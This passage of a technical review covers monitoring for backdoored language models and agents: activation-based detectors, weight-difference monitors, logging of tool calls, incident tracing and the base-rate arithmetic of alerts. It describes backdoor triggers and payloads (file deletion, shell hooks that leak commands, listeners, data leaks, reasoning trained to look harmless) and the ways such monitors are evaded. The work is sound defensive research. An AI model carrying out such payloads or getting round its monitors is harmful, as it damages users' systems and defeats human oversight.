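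δ_ℓ = h_ℓ₊₁ − h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state before the change and h_ℓ₊₁ is the hidden state after it. LCF then compares each entry of δ_ℓ with its usual value:

s_ℓ = √ Σⱼ [(δ_ℓⱼ − μ_ℓⱼ) / σ_ℓⱼ]²

where μ_ℓⱼ and σ_ℓⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of entry j on the clean prompts. Suppose a hidden state had only two entries. On clean prompts, a layer changes the first by 2.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the second by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A new prompt produces changes of 3.0 and 1.0, which are 1 and 5 standard deviations from the averages. The layer's score is √(1 + 25), or about 5.1. The first entry is further from its average, but the second accounts for most of the score because it normally hardly varies. Min and colleagues found that triggered prompts stand out most in entries of this kind.

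Some layers have larger scores than others, so LCF converts each s_ℓ into z_ℓ, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds that layer's average on clean prompts. It then combines the layers:

D = √[(z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)]

The vector z holds one value per layer, and z̄ is its average on clean prompts, which is close to zero. P is the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the layers' scores vary together. If two layers' scores have a correlation of 0.8, D is about 2.1 when both are two standard deviations above average, but about 6.3 when one is two above and the other is two below, because clean prompts very rarely produce that combination. Two hundred examples give only a rough estimate of the correlations between up to 48 layers, so Min and colleagues apply a standard correction called Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which moves the estimates towards zero.

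To set the threshold, they calculate D for each clean prompt using correlations estimated from the other 199. Including a prompt in its own estimate would make it look less unusual than it should. The threshold is the value that 10% of these scores exceed. If a new prompt scores higher, the system returns a safe message instead of an answer. The extra calculations slowed the model by less than 0.1%.

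Min and colleagues tested LCF on 56 combinations of four models, two payloads and seven kinds of attack. The payloads were a negative tone and refusal of harmless questions. The triggers included rare words, fixed phrases, unusual sentence structures and writing styles. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on average on 98% to nearly 100% of triggered prompts. The table gives the mean attack success rate after LCF blocked the prompts it flagged.

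| Model | Attack success | Attack success with excluded models | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

The headline averages exclude two backdoored models, one based on Llama-3-8B and one on Qwen2.5-14B. Both had the negative-tone payload and the same attack, which used several alternative triggers. They gave negative answers even to clean prompts, so clean and triggered prompts looked nearly the same internally, and about 77% of triggered prompts got past LCF. Excluding these models is reasonable because ordinary testing would probably expose a model that misbehaves without its trigger, but the failures show that LCF depends on the model behaving normally during calibration. The worst result included in the averages was a refusal backdoor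 in Llama-3-8B, which still succeeded 30% of the time.

Combining all the layers improved detection substantially for some models. The strongest signal was usually in the last third of the layers in Gemma-2-9B, but in Llama-3-8B it could be anywhere from layer 3 to layer 29. A version that used only the third-from-last layer missed 14.2% of triggered prompts on Qwen2.5-7B, and 70% for one backdoor. A probe that uses a single layer can miss triggered prompts for the same reason.

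LCF's detection rates are very good for a method that needs neither a reference model nor any knowledge of the trigger. CleanGen, which needs a reference model, let through fewer attacks on Llama-3-8B but more on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. LCF's main weakness is its false-positive rate, which would produce about 150,000 false alerts a day for the coding assistant. An operator can raise the threshold, but 200 examples are too few to determine which threshold would produce one false alarm in a thousand. Finding that threshold would take many thousands of clean prompts, which a busy service has.

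Those prompts also have to resemble the service's real traffic. Min and colleagues found that a baseline built from general instructions did not carry over to emails or coding questions. A coding assistant might need separate baselines for different kinds of request.

An LCF alert also indicates something unusual, which may not be a backdoor. On models without a backdoor, LCF flagged 92% to 100% of one common type of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training). It also flagged every prompt in which someone had hidden plain-text instructions that changed the model's task. Most operators would want to know about these prompts, but alerts about them could easily outnumber alerts about a backdoor trigger that appears once a day.

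Both payloads in the backdoor tests change the answer from its first few words. LCF was not tested on a security hole, which may appear much later in the answer. Anthropic's result is encouraging because the probe detected insecure code at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote it. Detection was weaker against some backdoors that Min and colleagues trained with knowledge of the monitor.

### Watching what fine-tuning changed

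Many models in use are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. If the operator has both sets of weights, subtracting one from the other shows exactly what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan use that difference to decide which activations to watch. For each of two weight matrices in a layer, they compute

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

and split the result into simpler parts by singular value decomposition:

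ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part describes one change to the layer. When the matrix's input points along vᵢ, the change adds to the output along uᵢ with strength σᵢ. The parts come in order of strength, so u₁ is the direction of the largest change. The monitor keeps the first 20 directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer.

While the model runs, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between each token's hidden state and each direction. It records the lowest and highest values in normal traffic and raises an alert when a new value falls outside that range. The method needs no triggered examples and no guess about the payload.

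The false-positive rate has a simple upper bound. Take one direction and n harmless requests, the last of which is new. If the requests are independent draws from the same traffic, the new one has a 1/n chance of having the highest value and a 1/n chance of having the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alert is therefore at most about

2t / n

The method ignores the last three layers, so a 32-layer model has 1,160 directions. After 45,000 harmless requests, the bound is about 5%. The measured rates on chat data were lower, between 0.2% and 0.7%, partly because a single request can fall outside several ranges and the bound counts each one separately.

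Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger, all of which made the model obey harmful requests when the trigger was present. In eight, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations once it had processed both the prompt and the answer. In the ninth, an adapter with several alternative triggers, it flagged 67%, or only 27% from the prompt alone. The researchers think it missed more here because some of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the normal traffic. When they trained a similar adapter with rarer triggers, the rate from the prompt alone rose to 53%, but the rate from prompt and answer together reached only 70%, so common trigger words are at most part of the explanation.

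The monitor also worked better on backdoored models that were trained well. Some of the models in an earlier version of the experiment wrote incoherent text because of poor training data, and the monitor flagged an average of 56% to 99% of their triggered conversations, depending on the trigger. After the researchers retrained the models on better data, it flagged 93% to 100%. This is fairly reassuring, since a competent attacker would want a model that writes well.

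A trigger in the calibration traffic is a more serious problem, because it widens the normal range, so later uses of the trigger may pass unnoticed. If one request in a million contains the trigger, a sample of 45,000 requests has about a 4% chance of including one. A full day of the coding assistant's traffic would lower the bound on false positives to about 0.2%, but would have a 63% chance of including the trigger. Calibrating on public conversations or the operator's own test prompts reduces this risk, but those may not resemble the real traffic closely enough.

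The extreme values also help with searching logs. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular open models and had another model describe the ten with the highest and lowest values in each direction. They found directions linked to refusals, mathematics, emoji and, to their surprise, instructions for an image generator. An operator could review the coding assistant's logs in the same way and would need to read only a few conversations per direction. The search can only find behaviour that occurs in the logged traffic.

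This approach suits poisoned adapters, since the adapter itself is the difference in weights. It is much less suited to poisoned pre-training data, because the base model would also contain the backdoor and subtracting its weights would remove most of the evidence.

### Do different backdoors have anything in common?

If different backdoors produced similar activations, a monitor trained on known backdoors could detect new ones. Mahmoud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for such similarities. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one prompt. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a tone.

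The team ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one and measured the average change in each feature:

Δᵢ = average of (feature i in the backdoored model − feature i in the clean model)

They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One made the model obey harmful requests, one made it print a threatening sentence, and one made it refuse to work without a password. Out of about 65,000 features, five were among the ten most changed for at least two of the backdoors. Two random sets of ten would share a feature only about 0.15% of the time, so the overlap is not a coincidence. But fine-tuning can change features for reasons unrelated to the trigger, so the overlap alone does not show that the features are part of the backdoors.

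The team tested this by changing the features while the model ran. Suppressing one feature completely stopped a fourth backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. Suppressing another cut by 96% the success rate of a backdoor that made the model misjudge the sentiment of film reviews. Strengthening a third produced the same misjudgements on 89% of prompts without the trigger. These results are good evidence that the features help to cause the behaviour, although no single feature controlled every backdoor. The effects were weaker when the team had planted the backdoor by editing the weights directly.

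The features were less successful at detection. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the backdoor that made the model obey harmful requests, then applied it unchanged to the others. Its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. Even at 0.81, the classifier would rank a harmless prompt as more suspicious than a triggered one about one time in five. The best single feature did better, scoring from 0.70 to 0.87, but an operator would probably need triggered examples to know which feature to use. The classifier beat a direction taken from weight differences, which scored between 0.25 and 0.63. That result is weak evidence about how well the method in *Watch the Weights* works, because the direction came from one backdoor and was tested on others, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan take their directions from the suspect model itself.

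All of these backdoors came from fine-tuning or from direct edits to the weights. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors that the GAPERON models acquired in pre-training. The developers of these models, which have about 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, planted harmless triggers for research. Each trigger is a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French or German.

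The team wanted to know which attention heads carry out the switch. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. To test a head, the researchers gave the model an English passage followed by a fake Latin trigger, and replaced that head's output with its average output after the real trigger. They then measured the effect on the first token of the French or German continuation, y:

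Δ = log p(y with the replacement) − log p(y without it)

A large Δ means that the head carries information about the trigger. The team ranked the heads in this way and took the top ten. They then repeated the test without a trigger, comparing passages in the target language with English ones, to find the ten heads most involved in ordinary choices of language. The Jaccard index measures how far two such sets overlap:

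J = number of heads in both sets / number of heads in either set

Across the models and languages, J was between 0.18 and 0.43, which means that the two sets of ten heads shared between three and six heads. The expected J by chance would be below 0.01. Removing the shared heads also made the models worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger. It had little effect on French text in the two larger models, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of French in the training data.

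Lasnier and colleagues conclude that these backdoors use the model's existing machinery for choosing a language. They suggest that methods that look for abnormal activations may therefore miss backdoors from pre-training. This is plausible, but they did not test any such method on the models. Such methods might still work, because between four and seven of the ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads, and a sudden switch to French after an English passage might look abnormal even if every head involved is ordinary. Running LCF on the GAPERON models would test this directly.

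Mahmoud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained before the backdoors existed, which also suggests that backdoors reuse parts of the original model. This could be a problem for monitors that look for unfamiliar activity, but it also means that a monitor could watch the heads that normally select French and raise an alert when they become active without French in the prompt or a request for it.

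Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether this would work for harmful backdoors. Any multilingual model needs some mechanism for choosing a language, and a language trigger can use it. A backdoor that writes insecure code might likewise use the mechanisms behind a clean model's ordinary mistakes, which could make it hard to distinguish from them. Or it might need its own attention heads, which would give an anomaly detector more to find.

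### What it costs to keep activations

A monitor can calculate its scores while the model runs and then discard the activations, but an operator who might want to investigate later has to decide how much to keep. In a 32-layer model the size of Llama 3 8B, the activations for one token position take up about 262 KB. Keeping only the last token of each prompt would take about 262 GB a day for the coding assistant. LCF's 32 layer scores, at 4 bytes each, take 128 bytes per request, or 128 MB a day.

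| Stored for each request | Size per day | What an investigator can do later |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, 1,000 tokens | 262 TB | Apply any new method |
| All layers, last prompt token | 262 GB | Try new probes and baselines at that position |
| One layer, last prompt token | 8 GB | Try new probes in that layer |
| 32 layer scores | 128 MB | Change the threshold or how the layers are combined |
| One final score | 4 MB | Change the threshold |

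A year of last-token activations takes up about 96 TB, which a large provider could afford to store, while a year of layer scores would fit on a laptop. The last-token activations are enough to rerun LCF with a better baseline, but not enough for the method in *Watch the Weights*, which needs activations from every token.

Layer scores lose much more information than the difference in size suggests. Each score records how far a layer's activity is from its usual pattern, but not in which direction. Two requests can have identical scores for unrelated reasons, so an investigator cannot tell whether a week of alerts came from one trigger or several unrelated anomalies. The investigator also cannot apply a probe developed after the request, or correct a baseline that turns out to have included triggered prompts.

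As a compromise, an operator could keep the last-token activations only for flagged requests and a small random sample for comparison. At LCF's false-positive rate of about 15%, the activations for flagged requests would take up 39 GB a day. But the operator would lose the activations of any triggered request that the monitor missed, which an investigator would most want if a better method appeared later. Replaying the prompt can recover them if the operator has kept it. Under zero data retention, a service that kept only the scores could not find out what caused them.

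## What can records of an agent's actions reveal?

A chatbot's payload is text, so whoever stores the conversation holds almost all the evidence. An agent's payload is usually an action, such as deleting a file, starting a program or opening a network connection. The model can't take these actions itself, so it writes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs, and a separate program called the harness executes the call. The harness can log every call it executes, and the operating system and the network can log the effects, even if the model leaves them out of its final answer.

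A backdoored model's dependence on tools also limits the damage it can do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that a model on a machine with no network access cannot contact an attacker, even if its weights contain a backdoor.

### Backdoors that issue commands

*Trained to betray*, a post from Microsoft's security researchers (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of the researchers also worked on *Kerkoporta*, a paper from the same month. For that paper, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built such backdoors by fine-tuning two open Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to issue a harmful tool call after reading a trigger. The trigger was a fixed string that reached the model through a tool's result, for example in a file it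 had opened, so the user never typed it.

In the paper's illustration, a user asks the agent to find "TODO" notes in some code. The search results contain the trigger, and the model makes the payload call alongside an ordinary search. Its final reply mentions only the notes. A log of tool calls would contain the payload, but a log of only the user's messages and the final replies would show nothing suspicious.

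Syros and colleagues did not test a monitor, but their three payloads would all leave traces on the machine.

| Payload | What the machine can record | Harmless activity that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Delete everything in the working folder | Many file deletions within seconds | Clearing out old build files |
| Add a hook to the shell's start-up file that sends each later command to the attacker | A change to the start-up file, then a connection after every command | Installing a programming tool that edits the same file |
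| Open a listener through which the attacker can control the machine | A new process waiting for incoming connections | Starting a local web server for testing |

A user would soon notice the deleted files, but the other two payloads let the agent finish its task, so logs matter more for detecting them. The start-up hook also keeps working after the agent has stopped. The agent's own log would therefore show the edit that added it but none of the commands leaked afterwards. Only the machine's network records could reveal those.

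An agent that can run shell commands can also alter log files on the same machine. Operators therefore need to copy the records somewhere the agent cannot reach, preferably as each event happens.

The attack needed a lot of poisoned data. With about 600 poisoned examples added to 2,400 clean ones, it succeeded 33% to 63% of the time on five code repositories outside the training data. Doubling the poisoned examples raised this to 84% to 95%. In a test of one payload, the attack never succeeded on these repositories with 240 or fewer poisoned examples. This would be a serious obstacle for an attacker who can slip only a few examples into another company's dataset, but not for someone who publishes their own poisoned checkpoint and can use as many as they like.

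The poisoned examples also taught the models to write in their reasoning that they had noticed the trigger and would issue the payload. When the team left those sentences out of the examples, the attack's success rate on the unfamiliar repositories fell from 95% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84% to zero for the larger one. Anyone who had stored and read the reasoning could have easily spotted this backdoor, which is a good reason to log reasoning where the service exposes it. But this method of detection may not keep working. Syros and colleagues cite researchers who trained a model to produce an attacker's output while its reasoning looked harmless, and they suggest that larger models might not need the explicit sentences.

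In another experiment, the team trained the models to react to the trigger only if the harness also offered CronList, a tool specific to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. With the tool available, the attack succeeded 63% of the time on the smaller model and 95% on the larger. The attack never succeeded without the tool or in a different harness. An investigator who replayed the prompt with a shorter list of tools would see normal behaviour and might wrongly clear the model. The log therefore has to include the available tools and the harness version as well as the messages.

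### Can a monitor recognise a harmful call?

Even if the log contains the call, a monitor may not recognise it as harmful. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors that make an agent send a user's private information to an attacker's server. In their tests, the attacker supplied poisoned training examples, published a model that already had the backdoor, or tampered with the websites and tools that a developer's "teacher" agent uses while generating training examples.

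In the last case, the attacker hides text on a web page or in a tool's result instead of editing the dataset directly. The text contains the trigger and an instruction to leak information. The teacher follows the instruction, the developer saves the session as a training example, and the new agent learns to leak information whenever it sees the trigger, even without the instruction.

The team used two standard sets of agent tasks. τ-Bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and WebArena has an agent use websites. When the team poisoned training examples directly, poisoning as little as 2% of them made the attack succeed more than 80% of the time. Tampering with the environment poisoned 200 of 4,000 examples for τ-Bench, and the agent then leaked information in every test task. For WebArena, it poisoned 1,242 of 54,000 examples, and the attack succeeded 92% of the time. Models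 that started with a backdoor kept it through further training on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

These attacks needed a far smaller share of poisoned data than the one in *Kerkoporta*, but the agents faced tasks much like their training examples. Syros and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often on familiar tasks, so such small shares may not be enough in new settings.

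Boisvert and colleagues then tested guardrails, models that screen an agent's inputs and outputs for signs of an attack. On the WebArena agent trained in the tampered environment, one guardrail cut the attack's success rate from 92% to 85%, and another made no meaningful difference. Neither stopped any attacks in the corresponding τ-Bench test.

They also asked three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether the agent's actions were malicious. The table gives the detection rate and then the false-positive rate.

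| Judge | WebArena | τ-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89% / 0% | 88% / 59% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% / 0% | 0% / 89% |
| GPT-5 | 29% / 0% | 23% / 34% |

The WebArena results for the two smaller models look excellent, but the test set has only 165 tasks. Zero false positives in a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%, which would mean almost 20,000 false alerts a day for the coding assistant. The judges were close to useless on τ-Bench, probably because a customer service agent routinely passes customers' details to other systems for legitimate reasons, so a judge has to use the whole conversation to identify a wrong transfer.

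The activation monitor from *Watch the Weights* detected every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless airline tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. For the airline tasks, which come from τ-Bench, the team had calibrated the monitor on tool-use conversations in a different style, so ordinary requests looked abnormal.

A simpler check, a network rule that allows only approved addresses, might have done better here. Each successful attack sent data to an address chosen by the attacker, so the rule would have blocked it and recorded the attempt. Boisvert and colleagues recognise this, but note that an attacker facing such a rule could instead delete data, change permissions or email the information through an approved service. Deletions and permission changes would still appear in a record of actions, but there would be no suspicious destination to identify them as an attack.

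### Does the user's request explain the action?

A monitor gets even less information from an agent that operates a screen, because the agent's actions are mostly clicks and typed text. *IDEA* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the user's request accounts for each action. Changing the request should change where a clean agent clicks. If a trigger on the screen controls the agent, changing the request may have little effect, while hiding the trigger has a large one.

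IDEA measures these effects in the model's hidden state just before it writes the action, so it requires access to the model's weights. It starts with a quick check of how far the hidden state is from those on clean steps. About 5% of clean steps and at least 98% of triggered steps are far enough away to get the full test.

In the full test, the monitor replaces the user's request with up to four others, each an instruction to click on a different visible item. It records how far the hidden state moves each time and takes the median. It then restores the original request, blurs up to four regions of the screen one at a time, and takes the largest movement. Unusual but harmless screens tend to produce large movements in both parts, so the monitor compares each result with clean steps that are equally unusual. This gives two numbers:

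u = how far the effect of blurring a region exceeds its normal value

v = how far the effect of changing the request falls short of its normal value

Both are in standard deviations. The score combines them:

ρ = √[max(u, 0)² + max(v, 0)²]

On one triggered step, u was 1.35 and v was 3.63, so the score was about 3.9. Negative values count as zero, so a normal result on one measure cannot cancel an abnormal result on the other. The operator sets the alarm threshold using only clean steps.

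Kou and colleagues trained five backdoors into a 3-billion-parameter model and aimed for a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The table compares IDEA with a simple alarm based only on how far the hidden state is from normal. The detection rates cover the triggered steps on which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Trigger and payload | IDEA | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|
| Icon in a corner; click a fixed place | 100% | 99.9% |
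| Banner; click the banner | 100% | 99.9% |
| Icon in a random place; click the icon | 96.2% | 53.2% |
| Icon in a corner; type the attacker's text | 99.9% | 100% |
| Faint pattern over the whole screen | 89.8% | 89.1% |

IDEA's average false-positive rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% of clean steps. The simple alarm did just as well on four of the five backdoors, so the third backdoor is the main evidence for the more elaborate test. The researchers chose the formula for ρ after seeing results on these five, then tried it on two new backdoored models. It detected 97.5% and 88.3% of the attacks, with false-positive rates of 0.9% and 0.8%. On each model, at least one simpler score did better, but no simpler score did well on both.

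The rates are per step, and an agent may take many steps to finish a task. At 0.8% per step, about 8% of harmless ten-step tasks would raise an alarm if the errors were independent. A service that handled a million steps a day would get 6,000 to 8,000 false alarms. Making the threshold stricter to meet a 0.5% target reduced average detection from 97% to 84%, and detection of the faint pattern fell to 57%.

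For an investigator, the most useful result is that IDEA's alarms track the backdoor firing rather than the trigger merely being on the screen. When a clean model, or a model with a different backdoor, was shown a trigger and ignored it, the alarm rate mostly stayed near normal and peaked at 3.7%. Two backdoors happened to use the same icon, so one model responded to the other's trigger and clicked inside it on 89.9% of steps. IDEA raised an alarm on 89.6% of them.

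An alarm doesn't prove that the weights contain a backdoor. Earlier research cited in *IDEA* found that clean agents also follow malicious pop-ups, and Kou and colleagues expect the monitor to flag any input that shifts the hidden state the way a trigger does. But each alarm also identifies the region of the screen that had the largest effect, which gives the investigator somewhere to look. The centre of that region lay inside the trigger on 86% to 99% of correct alarms for the first three backdoors in the table, but on only 49% for the one that types text.

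A monitor could test the coding assistant in the same way, by rerunning a suspicious step with a different request, then with parts of the tool results removed. If the agent opens a listener whether the user asked for "TODO" notes or a renamed function, the request does not explain the action. Kou and colleagues suggest extending their test to other inputs, such as the code of a web page, but they tested it only on screens.

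### Tracing an action back to its source

A trajectory log records, in order, what an agent observed and did: its plan, its tool calls, the results and anything it retrieved from memory. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) shows how much an investigator can learn from such a log, using the example of GPT-Researcher, an application that gathers material and writes reports. A user complained that a report contained false information. The log held the user's question (whether Nvidia's stock price was going up), the research plan, the addresses of the web pages the application read and its requests to the language model.

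The analyst suspected an error by the language model, a manipulated web page or a poisoned document in the application's knowledge base. The log was enough to rule out the model error and the web page. However, it did not show which function call had loaded the poisoned document, because trajectory logs describe an agent's activity at a higher level than individual lines of code. Cai and colleagues use the term "compromise entry point" for the function call that first brought in the malicious content. The source code contained 1,895 candidates, and the log eliminated only 377 of them. Checking the remaining 1,518 by hand would have taken hours.

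Their tool, Origin, automates much of this work. It traces how data moves between variables in the source code, then groups the variables by the kind of source they deal with, such as outside web pages or the application's own memory. The analyst can ask for the code that reads from the knowledge base and follow the data from there to the false report. In eight incidents across five applications, analysts using Origin found every entry point, and each search ended with a single candidate.

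Finding the entry point is most useful if the application logged the inputs to that call, because the analyst can then identify the exact file to remove. If it didn't, the developers at least learn where to add logging.

Origin is less helpful for a coding agent because it works on applications whose source code fixes the order of the steps. Cai and colleagues exclude agents whose language model decides what to do next. The incidents also involved malicious instructions and poisoned memory rather than backdoored models. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that a backdoor in the weights, a poisoned memory, a malicious plugin and an instruction hidden in a web page can all leave the same trace of tool calls.

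The input recorded at the entry point may help an investigator tell whether a hidden instruction or a backdoor caused an action. If the agent leaked a file because of a hidden instruction, the log should contain an instruction to leak it. In the attack by Syros and colleagues, the investigator would find only a meaningless string that doesn't explain why the agent opened a listener. An action with no visible instruction to perform it is a reason to suspect the model, though proving that a backdoor caused it takes further experiments. When the trigger is an entire codebase, as in Mada's study, there may be no odd string to find.

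### Joining the records

If a request triggers the coding assistant's backdoor, the evidence could be split between the hosting provider, the harness and operating system on the customer's laptop, and the customer's firewall. Each record may look ordinary until someone combines it with the others.

A shared identifier makes this possible. The provider and the harness can both store the tool call's identifier, but operating systems normally record a process by its number, its parent process and the time. The harness therefore has to log the number of each process it starts, and the systems' clocks have to agree. Even these records don't link the start-up hook's later connections to the agent, because those connections come from a shell that the user opened. To make that link, an investigator would have to notice that the hook's text matches an edit the agent made days earlier.

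Poisoned memory causes a similar gap. Cai and colleagues explain that the malicious content usually enters during one run and does damage in a later one. If the attacker changed a document outside the application, the application's logs record what followed but not the change itself.

Once the records are together, a monitor can look for combinations of actions. Suppose 2% of the coding assistant's million daily requests involve reading a file of passwords or keys, and 1% involve contacting a new address. Separate alerts would come to 20,000 and 10,000 a day. If the two actions were independent, only 200 requests would involve both. The real number would probably be higher, since installing private software often requires a key and a new connection, but it should still be far smaller than either separate total.

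Boisvert and colleagues recommend monitors like this, which judge each action against the agent's whole history. An attacker can respond by spreading the payload over several sessions, so the monitor would have to keep its history for longer than one request. The attacker can also avoid the extra action by hiding the payload in the requested code, as Mada did. A log of actions would then show only an expected edit to an expected file.

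## How rare can triggered behaviour be before monitoring misses it?

Whether a monitor reads prompts, activations or agents' actions, it can only find a backdoor if the trigger turns up in the records. Suppose a fraction p of requests contain the trigger, independently of one another. A single request lacks it with probability 1 − p, and n requests all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that a log of n requests contains at least one triggered request is therefore

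1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the coding assistant, p is one in a million. A one-day log of a million requests has a 63% chance of containing the trigger, and a three-day log has a 95% chance. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the same figures for harmful outputs in general, and say that such a model would produce at least one harmful output a day on average. About 37% of days would still have none.

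### What an empty log shows

An operator who has reviewed n requests and found nothing will want to know how common the triggered behaviour could still be. The usual answer is the rate at which an empty review would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a short article for surgeons, credits the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The article also warns against treating a run of operations without a complication as proof of safety.

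If analysts review 10,000 of the coding assistant's requests and find no triggered ones, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 triggered requests a day. To lower that limit to one in a million, they would have to review three million requests and again find none.

They would also have to recognise the payload every time. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. If d is the share of triggered requests that reviewers recognise, the chance of finding nothing is (1 − dp)ⁿ, and the bound becomes 3/(dn). Reviewers who recognise one payload in ten need ten times as many requests for the same bound. If the payload is a security hole that they always take for an ordinary mistake, d is zero and no number of requests gives a bound. In that case, storing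 more requests helps only if someone later invents a better check.

The rule of three has a worse problem when there is an attacker, because it assumes that p is a stable rate. In a backdoored model, the response to the trigger is stable, but the attacker may decide how often the trigger arrives. A random sample of March's traffic can bound the rate for March, but the attacker can wait until April to send the trigger. The attacker can also target customers whose requests the provider does not store. Those customers are missing from the sample, so it cannot bound their rate even for March.

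### Keeping only a sample

An operator might keep a random sample of traffic to save space or protect users. If the operator keeps 1% and the trigger arrives once a day, the chance that the sample includes at least one triggered request after t days is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. This reaches 50% after about 69 days and 95% after about 300. Keeping 10% shortens these times to about 7 and 29 days.

One captured request may not be enough. The earlier test for a pattern in vulnerable code needed about seven triggered requests, and a 1% sample would take 700 days on average to capture that many.

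An operator who has to sample can do it unevenly, for example by keeping every request that leads to a command and 1% of the rest. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests, for testing at OpenAI, sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting the estimated rates for the imbalance.

### When nearly every alert is false

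Keeping everything removes the sampling delay, but a monitor then has to pick out one request in a million. If d is its detection rate and f its false-positive rate, its precision is

precision = dp / [dp + f(1 − p)]

A monitor with a 99% detection rate and a 15% false-positive rate, close to what Min and colleagues measured for their activation monitor on two models, would raise about 150,000 alerts a day on the coding assistant for one true event. That is a precision of about 7 in a million. At one minute per alert, checking them would take 2,500 hours of work a day.

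For half the alerts to be real, dp has to equal f(1 − p), so f has to be about one in a million.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 150,000 | 7 in a million |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 1 in 2 |

A better detection rate hardly improves precision. In the top row, raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would increase precision only from 6.6 to 6.7 in a million.

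*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes the same problem in computer security. It considers a small network that produces a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. With perfect detection, two thirds of the alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% would be real at 1 in 1,000, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond by then. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the share at the lower false-positive rate would be 58%. The numbers of records and intrusions were assumptions, but the coding assistant's case is harder. Its trigger affects one record in a million instead of 20, so its monitor needs a false-positive rate 20 times lower for the same precision.

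Axelsson also predicted that the problem would get worse, because faster computers produce more records without attracting more intruders. Likewise, if the assistant's traffic grows tenfold while the attacker still uses the trigger once a day, the false alerts grow tenfold too.

The rule of three applies to false-positive rates too. To show that a monitor's rate is below one in a million, an operator would have to run it on three million harmless prompts, about three days of the coding assistant's traffic, without a false alert.

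### What improves the odds

An operator can pass one monitor's alerts to a second monitor. Suppose the second monitor flags 1% of harmless requests, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. The pair then flags 0.15 × 0.01, or 0.15%, of harmless requests, which leaves 1,500 false alerts a day. If the second monitor detects 90% of triggered requests, the pair detects 0.99 × 0.90, or about 89%, of them.

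In practice, the two monitors' mistakes will probably be correlated. Any monitor trained on normal traffic may flag a prompt in an obscure programming language as abnormal. If the second monitor flags 20% of the harmless requests that the first one flagged, 30,000 false alerts remain. The operator can measure this overlap on its own traffic. The overlap should be smaller when the monitors use different evidence, such as activations for one and network connections for the other.

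Grouping alerts by shared features of the input could help much more, even when single alerts are of little use. Over nine days, the coding assistant's trigger arrives about nine times, and the monitor has a 91% chance of flagging all nine requests. Suppose the trigger is a string that appears nowhere else in the traffic. If the string were harmless, the chance of nine alerts in nine requests would be 0.15⁹, or about 4 in 100 million. That is small enough to stand out even after correcting for a million candidate features, so the monitor could point to this trigger in nine days.

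This calculation also assumes that false alerts are independent, but requests from one unusual project share many features and may all raise alerts for the same harmless reason. The operator would get a list of suspicious groups, most of them probably harmless, but it should be far shorter than a list of 1.35 million separate alerts.

Grouping only works if the triggered behaviour repeats, and each repetition is another successful attack. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a similar dilemma for ordinary intrusion detectors. Responding to every signal is expensive, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes policies based on waiting times. The coding assistant's operator could block a suspicious command immediately but wait for more evidence before withdrawing the model.

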